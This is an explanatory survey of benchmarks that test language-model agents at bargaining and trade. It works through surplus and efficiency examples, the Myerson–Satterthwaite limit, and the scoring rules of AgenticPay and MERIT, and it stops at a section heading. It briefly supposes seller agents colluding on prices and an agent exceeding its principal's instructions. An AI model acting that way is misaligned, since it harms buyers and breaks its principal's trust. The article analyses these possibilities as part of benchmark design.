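# Benchmarks for negotiation and trade among language-model agents

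## What is being tested when language-model agents bargain and trade?

A benchmark for negotiation and trade is a test environment in which agents built on large language models haggle over prices, divide goods or take part in a simulated market, while researchers record and score the deals. An *agent* here is a language model that acts over many steps by sending messages, making offers and accepting deals. It acts for a *principal*, who is a person or firm, and deals with a *counterpart*, who is sometimes a human but more often another agent.

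Economists take such agents seriously because haggling accounts for a large part of the cost of using a market. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms and write contracts at very low marginal cost. They expect agents to appear first where people already hire human intermediaries, as in property and recruitment. They also expect customers to want evidence of how well an agent performs, some of it from benchmarks. That evidence was scarce until recently. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few benchmarks measured AI agents in multi-agent systems.

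### From an instruction to a payment

Someone who wants a camera might tell an agent, in ordinary language, roughly what it is worth to them and how soon they need it. The agent has to turn this into preferences it can act on. Shahidi and colleagues write that this can fail because people cannot put everything they want into words, or because the agent misreads what they do say. Better models should reduce the misreading, but people may still leave some preferences unstated. Unstated preferences matter more in some trades than others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about light, parks, schools and much else.

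Once the agent has found a seller, it opens a conversation. Most of the messages are free talk, which commits neither side. A *binding offer* is a structured proposal, such as a price of 90 with delivery tomorrow, that commits its sender if the counterpart accepts. The counterpart can accept, make another offer, or walk away. Once either side accepts an offer, the buyer pays. Agents now have standard protocols for payment, identity and tool use, though Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that none of these protocols determines who gets a scarce good.

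Benchmarks usually leave out the beginning and end of this sequence. Designers write the principal's values into the agent's instructions as numbers and stop the episode when an offer is accepted. An agent may therefore score very well and still misjudge what a real customer wanted.

In conversation, a party can reveal what it cares about, persuade, mislead, and bring in terms that have no place in a numeric bid. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) collected 6,682 conversations in which online workers played the buyer and seller of goods advertised on Craigslist. The workers talked up the goods, cited illness in the family, and bargained for extras, such as a couple of films with a DVD player. In one conversation, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275, and the buyer's private target is $192. The seller proposes $245 with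 free delivery, and they settle on $225 with the delivery still included.

The CraigslistBargain dataset records only the price of that deal, $225. Its scoring formula gives the buyer 1 at the target price, the seller 1 at the listing price, and both 0 at the midpoint. The buyer therefore scores about 0.2 and the seller about -0.2, and the delivery affects neither score.

Language can also change who gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Restricting the agents to numeric offers shifted gains from one party to the other, and which party benefited depended on which company had made the model.

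### One sale, worked through

A buyer values an item at 100, and the seller's cost is 60. These are their *reservation prices*, the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. Each figure is *private information*, known only to one side, as costs, values and deadlines often are. A party's *surplus* is what it gains from a deal compared with no deal. At a price of 80, each side gains 20. At 95, the buyer gains 5 and the seller gains 35. The *joint surplus*, the sum of both parties' gains, is 40 at either price.

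In the example so far, both sides get nothing if the negotiation fails. If the buyer could get an equally good item from another shop for 85, that would be the buyer's *outside option*. It would be worth 15, and the buyer would refuse to pay this seller more than 85. A change in the outside option can change the price a lot, even when the item and the seller stay the same.

Now add delivery. Fast delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. With delivery included, a price of *p* gives the two sides:

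- buyer's surplus = 100 + 20 − *p* = 120 − *p*
- seller's surplus = *p* − 60 − 5 = *p* − 65
- joint surplus = (120 − *p*) + (*p* − 65) = 55

The price cancels out when the buyer's and seller's gains are added together, so it only divides the surplus. The delivery term adds 15, raising the maximum joint surplus from 40 to 55. An agent that bargains well over price but never raises delivery can therefore reach at most 40 of the 55, or 73%. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds its AgenticPay benchmark on the same algebra.

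A *Pareto-efficient deal* is one that nobody can change to make one party better off without making another worse off. The sale at 80 without delivery is not Pareto-efficient, because adding delivery at any price between 85 and 100 would make both parties better off. At 90 with delivery, for example, the buyer gains 30 and the seller 25. Once delivery is included, any further change in price helps one side at the other's expense.

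Efficiency does not measure fairness, so many designers also compute the *Nash product*, the parties' surpluses multiplied together. For a fixed total, the product is highest when the surpluses are equal. The sale at 80 scores 20 × 20 = 400, and the sale at 95 scores only 5 × 35 = 175. With delivery, the product peaks at about 756, at a price of 92.5, where each side gains 27.5.

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, use the example of two hungry people sharing a pizza to distinguish kinds of negotiation. The number of slices each person gets is a distributive issue, because one person's gain is the other's loss. The amount of cheese is a compatible issue if both like cheese. When one person mainly wants more slices and the other mainly wants a thick crust, the game is integrative, and they can trade slices for crust. A test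 in which agents negotiate only a price can show how they divide value, but not whether they would find such a trade.

### Why full efficiency can be the wrong yardstick

It is tempting to mark agents against the maximum joint surplus and treat any shortfall as a failure of skill. A theorem from 1983 shows why that can be unfair. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer, under these conditions:

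- Each side knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw; the two draws are independent.
- Each valuation can fall anywhere in a known interval, and the two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both are risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average gain.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose by it.
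- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining rules have an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.) So even ideal bargainers must sometimes miss a worthwhile trade.

Buyers and sellers can miss profitable trades because each has an incentive to exaggerate. A buyer who values the item at 100 does better by acting as if the figure were lower, and a seller with a cost of 60 does better by acting as if it were higher. Each risks losing the deal in return for a better price if it goes through. When the true gap between their figures is narrow, the exaggerations exceed it and the deal fails. Cleverer rules do not help, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a procedure in which both sides report their valuations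 honestly, and in such a procedure the payments needed to make honesty worthwhile in every profitable case exceed the gains from trade.

When the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that even the best possible rules produce a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. One simple game reaches this optimum. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of the true value plus 8.3, and the seller asks two-thirds of the true cost plus 25. With a value of 100 and a cost of 60, the bid is 75 and the ask is 65, so they trade at 70. If the cost is 80 instead, the ask is 78.3 and the bid is still 75, so they miss a trade that would have produced a surplus of 20.

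Under the rule, only 9/16 of worthwhile trades happen, about 56%. The lost trades are those with the smallest gains, so the traders still get 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84%. A pair of agents that scored 84% here would be doing as well as self-interested bargainers can.

Whether the theorem applies depends on how a test's designers draw the numbers. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, draw the seller's price for a kilogram of rice from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's from $2.10 to $3.00. The ranges do not overlap, so a price of $2.10 always suits both sides and it is reasonable to expect full efficiency. Their five models closed between 97.5% and 100% of deals, but this is little evidence of how the same models would fare when a deal might not be worth making. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) draws both numbers from 20 to 100, tells the agents so, and then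 discards the pairs with nothing to gain, without the agents' knowledge. For numbers drawn from that range, the gain-maximising rules lead to a trade only when the buyer's number exceeds the seller's by at least 20. A third of the retained negotiations have a surplus of 15 or less, and bargainers who followed those rules without learning each other's numbers would complete none of them.

People can nevertheless exceed the theoretical limit. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), participants talked before playing the game just described, and efficiency rose above the equilibrium level, especially when they talked face to face. Pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both valuations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the participants were more candid than the self-interested bargainers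 it assumes. A very high efficiency score for agents is therefore ambiguous, since it may come from candour that increases the joint surplus but would let a less candid counterpart exploit the agent's principal.

The limit also becomes less strict as markets grow. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers increases, so it is fair to hold a simulated market with hundreds of traders to a stricter standard than a single buyer and seller.

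An alternative is to compare agents with what theory predicts for the game. The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* does this for a case where only the buyer has private information. Its agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and, before counting the cost of waiting, captured 95.4% of the surplus available to fully informed parties. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and the cost of that delay was 21–34% of the same surplus.

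### Three things a score can measure

No single score can serve everyone with a stake in these negotiations, because they want to know different things. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate for them wants to know how much it will win. A platform hosting the negotiation may care more about whether the two sides reach the deal that is best for them jointly, and a regulator may care more about what happens to prices and buyers when thousands of agents trade at once.

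*Skill for the principal* is the surplus an agent secures for its own side, counting both failed and successful negotiations. It depends heavily on the opponent. In *self-play*, a model plays against a copy of itself, and if it plays both roles equally often, its average share of the joint surplus is one half regardless of its skill. To compare skill, researchers need *cross-play*, in which different models meet, or a *scripted counterpart*, a program that follows a fixed policy and is not a language model.

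A stubborn agent can look better than it is if only successful negotiations are counted. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had small neural networks negotiate with people in a game worth up to 10 points a side. A network trained to imitate human dialogue reached agreement 76.5% of the time and earned 6.2 points per agreed deal. A version trained to maximise its own points, which also planned ahead, earned 8.0 points per agreed deal but reached agreement only 57.2% of the time. Averaged over all games, the second network did no better than the imitator (4.6 points against 4.7), and its human opponents averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for people who faced the imitator.

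*The quality of the joint outcome* covers the *deal rate* (the share of negotiations that end in agreement), the share of the maximum joint surplus the parties reach, whether deals are Pareto-efficient, and the Nash product. Each can be high or low regardless of which side gains more. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, published in May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed about 99% of deals or more under every condition, but the division of the surplus varied widely. The buyer took 70% when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and 32% when only the buyer knew them. Contrary to theory, the less informed side got the larger share in both cases.

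*The behaviour of the market* is measured by *welfare*, which is the total surplus in a market or the surplus of one side, such as consumers. Welfare is a poor guide to any single trader's skill. Aldridge describes a classic 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, in which simulated traders bid at random but were barred from making trades at a loss. In a well-designed auction market, they achieved efficiency close to that of human traders. High efficiency in a market of language-model agents may likewise result from the market's rules rather than the agents' skill.

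Good results for individual principals also don't guarantee a good market. If two sellers, each with a cost of 60, compete for the buyer in the example, competition should push the price down towards 60. If both sellers' agents instead hold out for 95 and one of them sells, that agent has done very well for its principal, and the joint surplus is still 40. Only the buyer's surplus of 5 shows the problem. In *collusion*, supposed competitors coordinate in this way and leave the other side of the market worse off than competition would. A market can also suffer without any coordination. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often gains from an agent that is less desperate to agree, and that if everyone chooses such agents, the result could be a race to the bottom in which deals fail and surplus disappears.

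### From human experiments to simulated markets

The design of these tests is older than language models. Economists and psychologists have long given pairs of people private values, let them bargain, and compared the results with theory. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, by McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, for instance, compared pairs who could talk face to face, pairs who could only write, and pairs who could not communicate. Computer scientists then collected bargaining conversations on a larger scale as training data. For Deal or No Deal, Lewis and colleagues recorded 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls without knowing each other's values. Researchers still use their measures of points, agreement rate and Pareto-efficiency. A year later, He and colleagues created CraigslistBargain because they found that most messages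 in such games were bare offers, with little of the questioning and persuasion of a real sale.

Large language models could already hold a conversation, so researchers could have them bargain without a training corpus. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023) had models play against and learn from each other, though *GNOME* (2024) reports that only some of them improved. In January 2024, Davidson and colleagues reported self-play agreement rates between 19% and 61% for six models of the time, with GPT-4 at 28%. A month later, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024). *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) already treats its results as outdated by newer models. Models now routinely reach agreement in many two-party tests, and researchers have turned to richer contracts and larger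 groups. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another. Magentic Marketplace, an open-source market simulation, appeared the same year. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a single seller must decide how long to sound out many buyers, whose budgets it cannot see, before concentrating on one.

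| Benchmark | Parties | Issues | Opponent | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal, 2017 (Lewis and colleagues) | 2 | Division of 5–7 items of three types | People; a model trained to imitate them | Points, agreement rate, share of Pareto-efficient deals |
| CraigslistBargain, 2018 (He and colleagues) | 2 | Price; side offers arise in talk but go unscored | People | Utility from price, human-likeness |
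| Structured negotiation games, 2024 (Davidson and colleagues) | 2 | One or two | Self-play and cross-play | Own and combined payoff, agreement rate, consistency, instruction-following |
| NegotiationArena, 2024 (Bianchi and colleagues) | 2 | Exchange of resources, split of a sum, or price | Cross-play | Win rate, average payoff |
| Used Car Salesbots, 2026 (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | 2 | Price | Self-play | Deal rate, each side's share, honesty, credulity |
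| Supply-chain bargaining, 2026 (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*) | 2 | Quantity and payment | Language-model agents | Agreement rate, surplus and its division, rounds compared with equilibrium |
| AgenticPay, 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 2, up to many buyers and sellers | Price and service terms | Same model in both roles | Separate joint, buyer and seller scores |

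## How is a conversation turned into a deal that can be scored?

To score a negotiation, researchers have to establish whether the agents agreed, on which terms, and what those terms were worth to each side. Liu and colleagues designed the AgenticPay benchmark so that a program can establish all three without interpreting the agents' prose. The current version, from November 2026, has 160 tasks set in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental.

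### From messages to a contract

Each agent's instructions contain its own principal's figures for the item and the possible terms, and neither agent sees the other's. Both agents see the public product data, which include text and pictures.

The agents then take turns writing to each other, for at most 20 rounds. Each message combines prose with a structured contract that fills in the negotiable fields, such as price, delivery speed and return policy, or the length of a lease. A small program called a parser extracts the contract from the message. A deal exists only when both sides have proposed identical contracts. If the buyer in the running example proposes a price of 90 with fast delivery, and the seller replies with a contract for 90 and standard delivery, there is no deal yet, even if the seller writes "agreed" in the prose.

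Finally, the program checks the contract against the hidden preferences. The agreement is invalid if either side would score below zero, which is worse than no deal. An agreement at 125 with fast delivery would fail because the buyer values the item and the delivery at 120 together.

### From a contract to a number

The utilities have the same form as the surpluses in the running example. For a price *p* and a set of other terms *x*:

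- buyer's utility: *U*<sub>b</sub> = *V* + *b*(*x*) − *p*
- seller's utility: *U*<sub>s</sub> = *p* − *C* − *c*(*x*)

Here *V* is the buyer's value for the item and *C* is the seller's cost. The buyer gains *b*(*x*) from the other terms, and they cost the seller *c*(*x*), which is negative if the seller benefits from them. As before, the price cancels, so the maximum joint surplus depends only on the terms:

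- *S*<sub>max</sub> = the largest value of *V* − *C* + *b*(*x*) − *c*(*x*) over all possible *x*

In the running example, *S*<sub>max</sub> is the 55 available with fast delivery.

AgenticPay's main score, GlobalScore, uses each side's utility as a fraction of this maximum: *r*<sub>b</sub> = *U*<sub>b</sub>/*S*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> = *U*<sub>s</sub>/*S*<sub>max</sub>. For a valid deal in round *t*:

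- GlobalScore = *g*<sup>*t*−1</sup> × (*D* + 4*r*<sub>b</sub>*r*<sub>s</sub>*W* + *E*)

The constants are *g* = 0.99, *D* = 10 for completing a deal, *W* = 80 for its quality and *E* = 10 for efficiency. The product *r*<sub>b</sub>*r*<sub>s</sub> is the rescaled Nash product. It is at most one quarter, when each side gets half of the maximum, so multiplying by 4 makes its maximum 1. A perfect deal in the first round therefore scores 100.

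The table applies the formula to deals from the running example, all reached in round 5, when the discount is 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.961.

| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus | 4*r*<sub>b</sub>*r*<sub>s</sub> | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, standard delivery | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.529 | 59.9 |
| 90, fast delivery | 30 | 25 | 55 | 0.992 | 95.4 |
| 110, fast delivery | 10 | 45 | 55 | 0.595 | 64.9 |
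| 115, fast delivery | 5 | 50 | 55 | 0.331 | 44.6 |

### What the formula rewards

The quality term combines efficiency with equality. If a pair reaches a share *r* of the maximum and the buyer takes a fraction *s* of that share, the term equals *r*² × 4*s*(1 − *s*). The first factor is the efficiency squared, so a pair that misses fast delivery and reaches 73% of the maximum gets at most 53% of the quality points. The second factor is 1 for an equal split and falls to 0 if one side takes everything.

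These two factors can conflict. The deal at 110 with fast delivery achieves the full joint gain of 55, while the deal at 80 without it achieves only 40, yet the first scores only five points higher. If the price with fast delivery rises above about 111.4, that deal scores lower than the one at 80. At 115, it scores 44.6, well below the deal at 80, even though the joint gain is still 55. GlobalScore is therefore not a measure of efficiency, since a low score may reflect a lopsided price rather than unrealized gains.

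Every valid deal receives both *D* and *E*, however inefficient it is, so the two constants work as a single bonus of 20 points. In the first round, a deal worth a few cents to each side scores about 20, and so does a fully efficient deal that gives almost the whole surplus to one side. The nominal penalty for failure is 15 points, but the formula scales this down, and a negotiation that runs out of rounds loses only about 2.6.

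AgenticPay scores a deal worth a few cents to the buyer at least about 20 points higher than no deal, though a real buyer would see almost no difference between the two. Developers who tuned an agent to this score would teach it to close nearly any deal both sides could tolerate. Speed has little effect on the score. A perfect deal reached in the twentieth round still scores 82.6, so agents lose little by spending several rounds finding out what the other side wants.

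### Should a hard bargainer lose marks?

A seller's agent that holds out for a price of 110 instead of 90, with fast delivery in both cases, earns its principal another 20 but lowers GlobalScore by 30.5 points. Whether this should count as worse performance depends on whom the score is for.

There is a good case for deducting the marks. The seller's extra 20 comes entirely from the buyer, so a platform that serves both gains nothing from it. Holding out also puts the deal at risk, because the seller's agent does not know how much the buyer can pay. And an agent should follow its instructions. In AgenticPay's original version, these told the seller's agent to seek a deal that benefited both parties, and told both agents to close only when the price seemed "reasonably balanced". An agent that pushed the price to 110 would have done something its principal had not asked for.

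The opposing case is that an agent should serve its principal's interests. A person who hires an estate agent to sell a house would be angry to learn that the agent had accepted less in order to make the buyer equally happy. An equal split is also not always fair. Suppose the buyer has an outside option worth 15, such as the other shop in the earlier example. The Nash product is normally calculated from each side's gain over its outside option, so the best price with fast delivery is 85, which gives the buyer 35 and the seller 20. That deal gets a GlobalScore of 90.3 in round 5, lower than the 95.4 for a price of 90.

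The discrepancy becomes much larger with competition. Suppose two identical sellers compete for this buyer and drive the price with fast delivery down to 66, just above their cost of 65. The buyer gains 54 and the successful seller gains 1. The same formula would give that sale about 25 points. If the sellers instead colluded and held out for 92.5, the score would be 96. An equal split is a reasonable target for two isolated parties with similar bargaining positions, but in a competitive market it can reward the kind of collusive price that a regulator would want to prevent.

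Some test environments prioritize the principal's gain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five frontier models played a round-robin tournament of 15,000 negotiations. The effective strategies used a sequence of offers to charge more to counterparts willing to pay more, which economists call price discrimination. Weaker models did well only when the gap between the two reservation prices was wide enough to make up for a poor strategy. GlobalScore would deduct points for successful price discrimination whenever it made the split uneven.

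GlobalScore therefore suits a platform that wants equal splits better than it suits someone choosing an agent. Benchmark designers can serve both by publishing *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> for every negotiation alongside any combined score. AgenticPay reports buyer and seller scores separately, and TERMS-Bench, another negotiation benchmark, has separate diagnostic measures.

### What the current version found

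Liu and colleagues tested three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. Gemini had the best GlobalScore, at 42.3 out of 100. The average across models was 5.7 points lower in larger markets than in two-party tasks.

No model timed out in more than 8.2% of negotiations. A negotiation that finishes on time can still end in a poor or invalid deal, because two agents can agree on a contract that leaves one side with a negative payoff. On average, the models achieved between 57% and 67% of the maximum joint surplus.

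The formula still makes the results look worse than those shares suggest. If every deal had been valid, equal and immediate, an average share of 0.67 would have produced a score of at least 55.9. Uneven splits, delays and failed or invalid deals must account for the rest of the shortfall. A score of 100 is also not a realistic target for every task, given the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite.

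The first version of AgenticPay, from February 2026, made the models look much better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.9, Gemini 3 Flash 82.2 and GPT-5.2 81.7, and all three reached a deal every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 32.5 and timed out in 48.6% of its negotiations. In that version's 111 text-only tasks, the agents negotiated only price. Any price between the two reservation prices captured the full joint surplus, so agents could not lose points by overlooking a useful delivery term or return policy.

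The tasks became harder between the two versions, and the models and scoring weights changed, so the drop from 86.9 to 42.3 doesn't show that models have become worse at negotiating. The earlier version gave 30 points for completion, 55 for quality and 15 for efficiency, compared with 10, 80 and 10 now.

An experiment from the February version shows how much the division of money can affect such a score. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides, with different personalities written into its instructions. An aggressive seller and a budget-conscious buyer together scored 92.7. When the aggressive seller faced a busy professional instead, the score was 44.1. The joint surplus was the same at every acceptable price, so apart from any delays or failed deals, the gap of nearly 49 points reflects only who got the money. Changing one side's instructions moved the score almost as far as replacing Claude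 Opus 4.5 with Llama 3.1 8B.

In the main experiments of both versions, each model played both buyer and seller. This self-play makes sense for a joint score, but the main results cannot show whether Gemini would get a better price from GPT than GPT would from Gemini, or whether a poor deal came from a weak buyer or a weak seller.

A joint score from self-play describes a pair of agents, and the same model can do much better with another partner. In the February version's simplest tasks, with one buyer, one seller and one product, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.8 against itself but averaged 65.0 in negotiations with other models. Its stronger partners evidently helped it reach many deals that two copies of Llama would have lost.

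Self-play may also overstate how reliably agents from different companies would reach agreement. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally closed more deals with opponents from the same family. GPT-4o mini was the exception.

### A score fitted to human judgements

The same work introduced AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine market settings, including monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. Its MERIT score takes the buyer's side. It is a weighted sum of three quantities:

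- Consumer surplus, *CS* = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- Negotiation power, *NP* = (seller's opening ask − price) / (seller's opening ask − seller's cost)
- Acquisition ratio, *AR*, which measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted

To find the weights, Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 20 pairs of negotiations between models. Some pairs concerned the same product at different prices, and others made the worker weigh a cheaper substitute against the item the buyer really wanted. The workers chose the negotiation that seemed better for the buyer. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one negotiation over another depends on the difference between their scores. This gave:

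- MERIT = 1.0139 × *CS* + 0.8812 × *NP* + 1.1049 × *AR*

The three weights add up to 3, the highest possible score. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.68. AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, and random guessing gives 0.5. People evidently care about getting the right item as well as a low price.

MERIT and GlobalScore rank the same deals very differently. In the running example with price as the only issue, the maximum joint surplus is 40. Suppose the seller opens at 130.

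| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | MERIT, out of 3 | GlobalScore in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 5 | 2.81 | 52.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 2.24 | 96.1 |
| 95 | 5 | 35 | 1.67 | 52.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 1.48 | 19.2 |

A lower price always raises the MERIT score, so a buyer's agent scores higher when its hard bargaining succeeds. GlobalScore is higher for deals nearer the middle, and it is the same for a deal that favours the buyer as for one that favours the seller equally.

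MERIT, however, also gives points for a deal that gains the buyer nothing. A buyer who pays 100 scores 1.48, almost half of the maximum, while a failed negotiation scores 0. Most of the 1.48 comes from acquiring the right item, whose value the buyer's limit already includes, and the rest comes from the fall in price since the opening ask. The workers' choices in the survey determined how to weigh price against product, but they did not establish the large gap between this deal and a failed negotiation. The score of 0 for failure is an assumption that the researchers took from economic theory.

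A higher opening ask can also raise the MERIT score without making the buyer better off. If the seller opened at 200 instead of 130 and still sold at 80, MERIT would rise from 2.24 to 2.37. This matters less when every model faces the same scenario with the same asking price, but it makes scores hard to compare across scenarios.

The acquisition ratio is also a rough proxy for what a buyer wants, because it is based on the similarity between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words). A buyer who wanted a DSLR camera gets 1.00 for a DSLR, 0.59 for an action camera and 0.57 for a film camera. Since these scores only measure similarity in text, a photographer might find the action camera useless despite its score.

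Oh and colleagues then put the MERIT formula in the buyer's prompt and told the agent to maximise it. GPT-4o's average MERIT score on single-product tasks rose from 1.127 to 1.662 against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. This shows that the model could pursue a stated objective, but it is weaker evidence that the model negotiated better in general, because the same formula was used as both the instruction and the test. Gemma 3 27B, acting as a judge, also preferred the resulting negotiations, typically in 70% to 83% of comparisons with the ordinary prompt. It was asked to assess outcome, budget and product features from the buyer's side, so its criteria overlapped with MERIT's.

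### Separating offers from talk

Other designs focus on recording the deal correctly. AgoraBench has agents divide each turn into private thoughts, a message to the other side, and an action, such as a bid at a stated price, a rejection or an acceptance. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* separates binding offers from messages by having agents negotiate through tool calls, which are structured commands to a program. The researchers use the same environment to train models by reinforcement learning, which requires a program to score each negotiation.

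*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) specifies a format for negotiation messages. An offer must contain a turn number, a deadline and a proposed share of each issue. An acceptance must refer to a particular earlier offer, and an agent that walks away must give a reason code. In one version, a checking program intercepts each message and returns to the sender any that break the rules.

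Under AgenticPay's matching rule, an agent has to reproduce the whole contract and can lose a deal by getting one field wrong. Accepting by reference, as in "accept offer 4", avoids this risk because the agent has no fields to copy. However, matching confirms that both sides have the same terms in mind.

Requiring an exact match can produce failures that look strange to a person. AgenticPay's *Configuration* documentation gives an example for price-only tasks that sets the tolerance for price agreement at zero. In the February results, 43.5% of the failed negotiations between copies of Qwen3-14B came within 5 price units of agreement, as did 46.3% of those between copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The products cost at least $350, so either side could have closed such a gap with a small concession.

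It is better to record these near misses as failures and report them separately, since the agents had a clear way to accept and did not use it. If a designer counted them as deals by allowing a tolerance of 5, the program would have to make up a price that neither agent had accepted.

Albayaydh and Zhao compared free conversation with structured messages in a game where two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a combined 400 points, the maximum. Splitting both goods equally yields 300, which is 75% efficiency. Each condition had 30 trials per model.

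| Model | Message format | Deal rate | Mean efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after audit) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
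| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The structured format raised the measured deal rate to 100% for both models but improved the quality of the deals much less. Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to the 75% that an equal split would give. A clear message format helps researchers see what the agents agreed, but the agents still have the harder task of discovering what each of them wants. Both models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for stronger ones.

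### When the parser gets it wrong

In an early run of the experiment in the first row of that table, the program that searched the free conversations for acceptances had a bug and found agreement in only 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's negotiations. After Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the bug and ran the trials again, the figure was 90%. They then read the three remaining failures. In one, the agents had clearly agreed on 60 units of A and 40 of B but had not used the word "accept". In another, the word appeared, but the program required it to be on a line of its own. In the third, an agent was confused and accepted its own counter-offer. The first two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%.

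The corrected figures show no meaningful difference in reliability between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, which had originally scored 70% and 93.3%. Much of the apparent benefit of structured messages also disappeared, because it had come from the program missing agreements written in ordinary prose.

Another bug affected a sealed-bid auction in the same project. The program took the first number in a reply as the bid, but Llama 4 Scout sometimes wrote numbered reasoning before its answer, so it appeared to misstate its valuation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the program reading the last number instead, the model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials.

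A looser parser can make the opposite mistake of finding deals that do not exist. In one of AgenticPay's published dialogues, a buyer offers $750 for five nights in a beachfront flat and ends the message with "Deal?" The seller accepts only in the next message. A program that looked for the word "deal" would have closed the negotiation too early. It would have recorded the right price because the seller went on to accept, but if the seller had replied with $760, it would have recorded an agreement that never happened.

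Prices are also easy to misread. AgenticPay's February instructions require agents to state the total price, so an order of 10,000 units at $0.40 each appears as $4,000. An agent that wrote the unit price instead could appear to have sold the whole order for $0.40.

A language-model judge that reads the transcript would avoid some of these errors, because it would recognize an agreement phrased in unexpected words. It would still have to classify a reply such as "that works if you include delivery" as an acceptance or a counter-offer. Two judges could classify the same reply differently, so replacing the judge could change the deal rate even if the negotiations stayed the same. The judge may also make more errors with some models than others, because some write more ambiguously. A benchmark could then rank models partly by how easily the judge can interpret them.

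For these reasons, a program should determine the deal from structured offers and acceptances, and researchers should check its results by reading a sample of the transcripts. They also need to save the values assigned to each agent. Albayaydh and Zhao logged the conversations but not which set of valuations each trial used, so when they found the two missed agreements, they could not calculate how efficient those deals were.

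## Which opponents should an agent be tested against?

A score depends on both agents in a negotiation, as AgenticPay's results for Llama showed, and this is also true of stronger models. In the round-robin tournament from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, OpenAI's o3 took 61.8% of the surplus when it bought from DeepSeek-V3, but only 32.3% when it bought from a copy of itself. The goods, instructions and reservation prices were the same in both cases, so a benchmark with only one of these sellers could make o3 look much stronger or weaker as a buyer, depending on which seller it used.

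Researchers can choose among four kinds of opponent:

| Opponent | What the results can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model (self-play) | Whether two copies find good deals together, and which role gains more | No evidence of who would gain more against another model |
| Other models (cross-play) | Which model gains more from a particular set of opponents | The ranking depends on the set |
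| A program with fixed rules (scripted counterpart) | How far an agent falls short of the best play against that program | Real counterparts may behave differently |
| People | How an agent fares against human counterparts | Sessions are few and expensive, and people differ in skill and effort |

### Reading a self-play result

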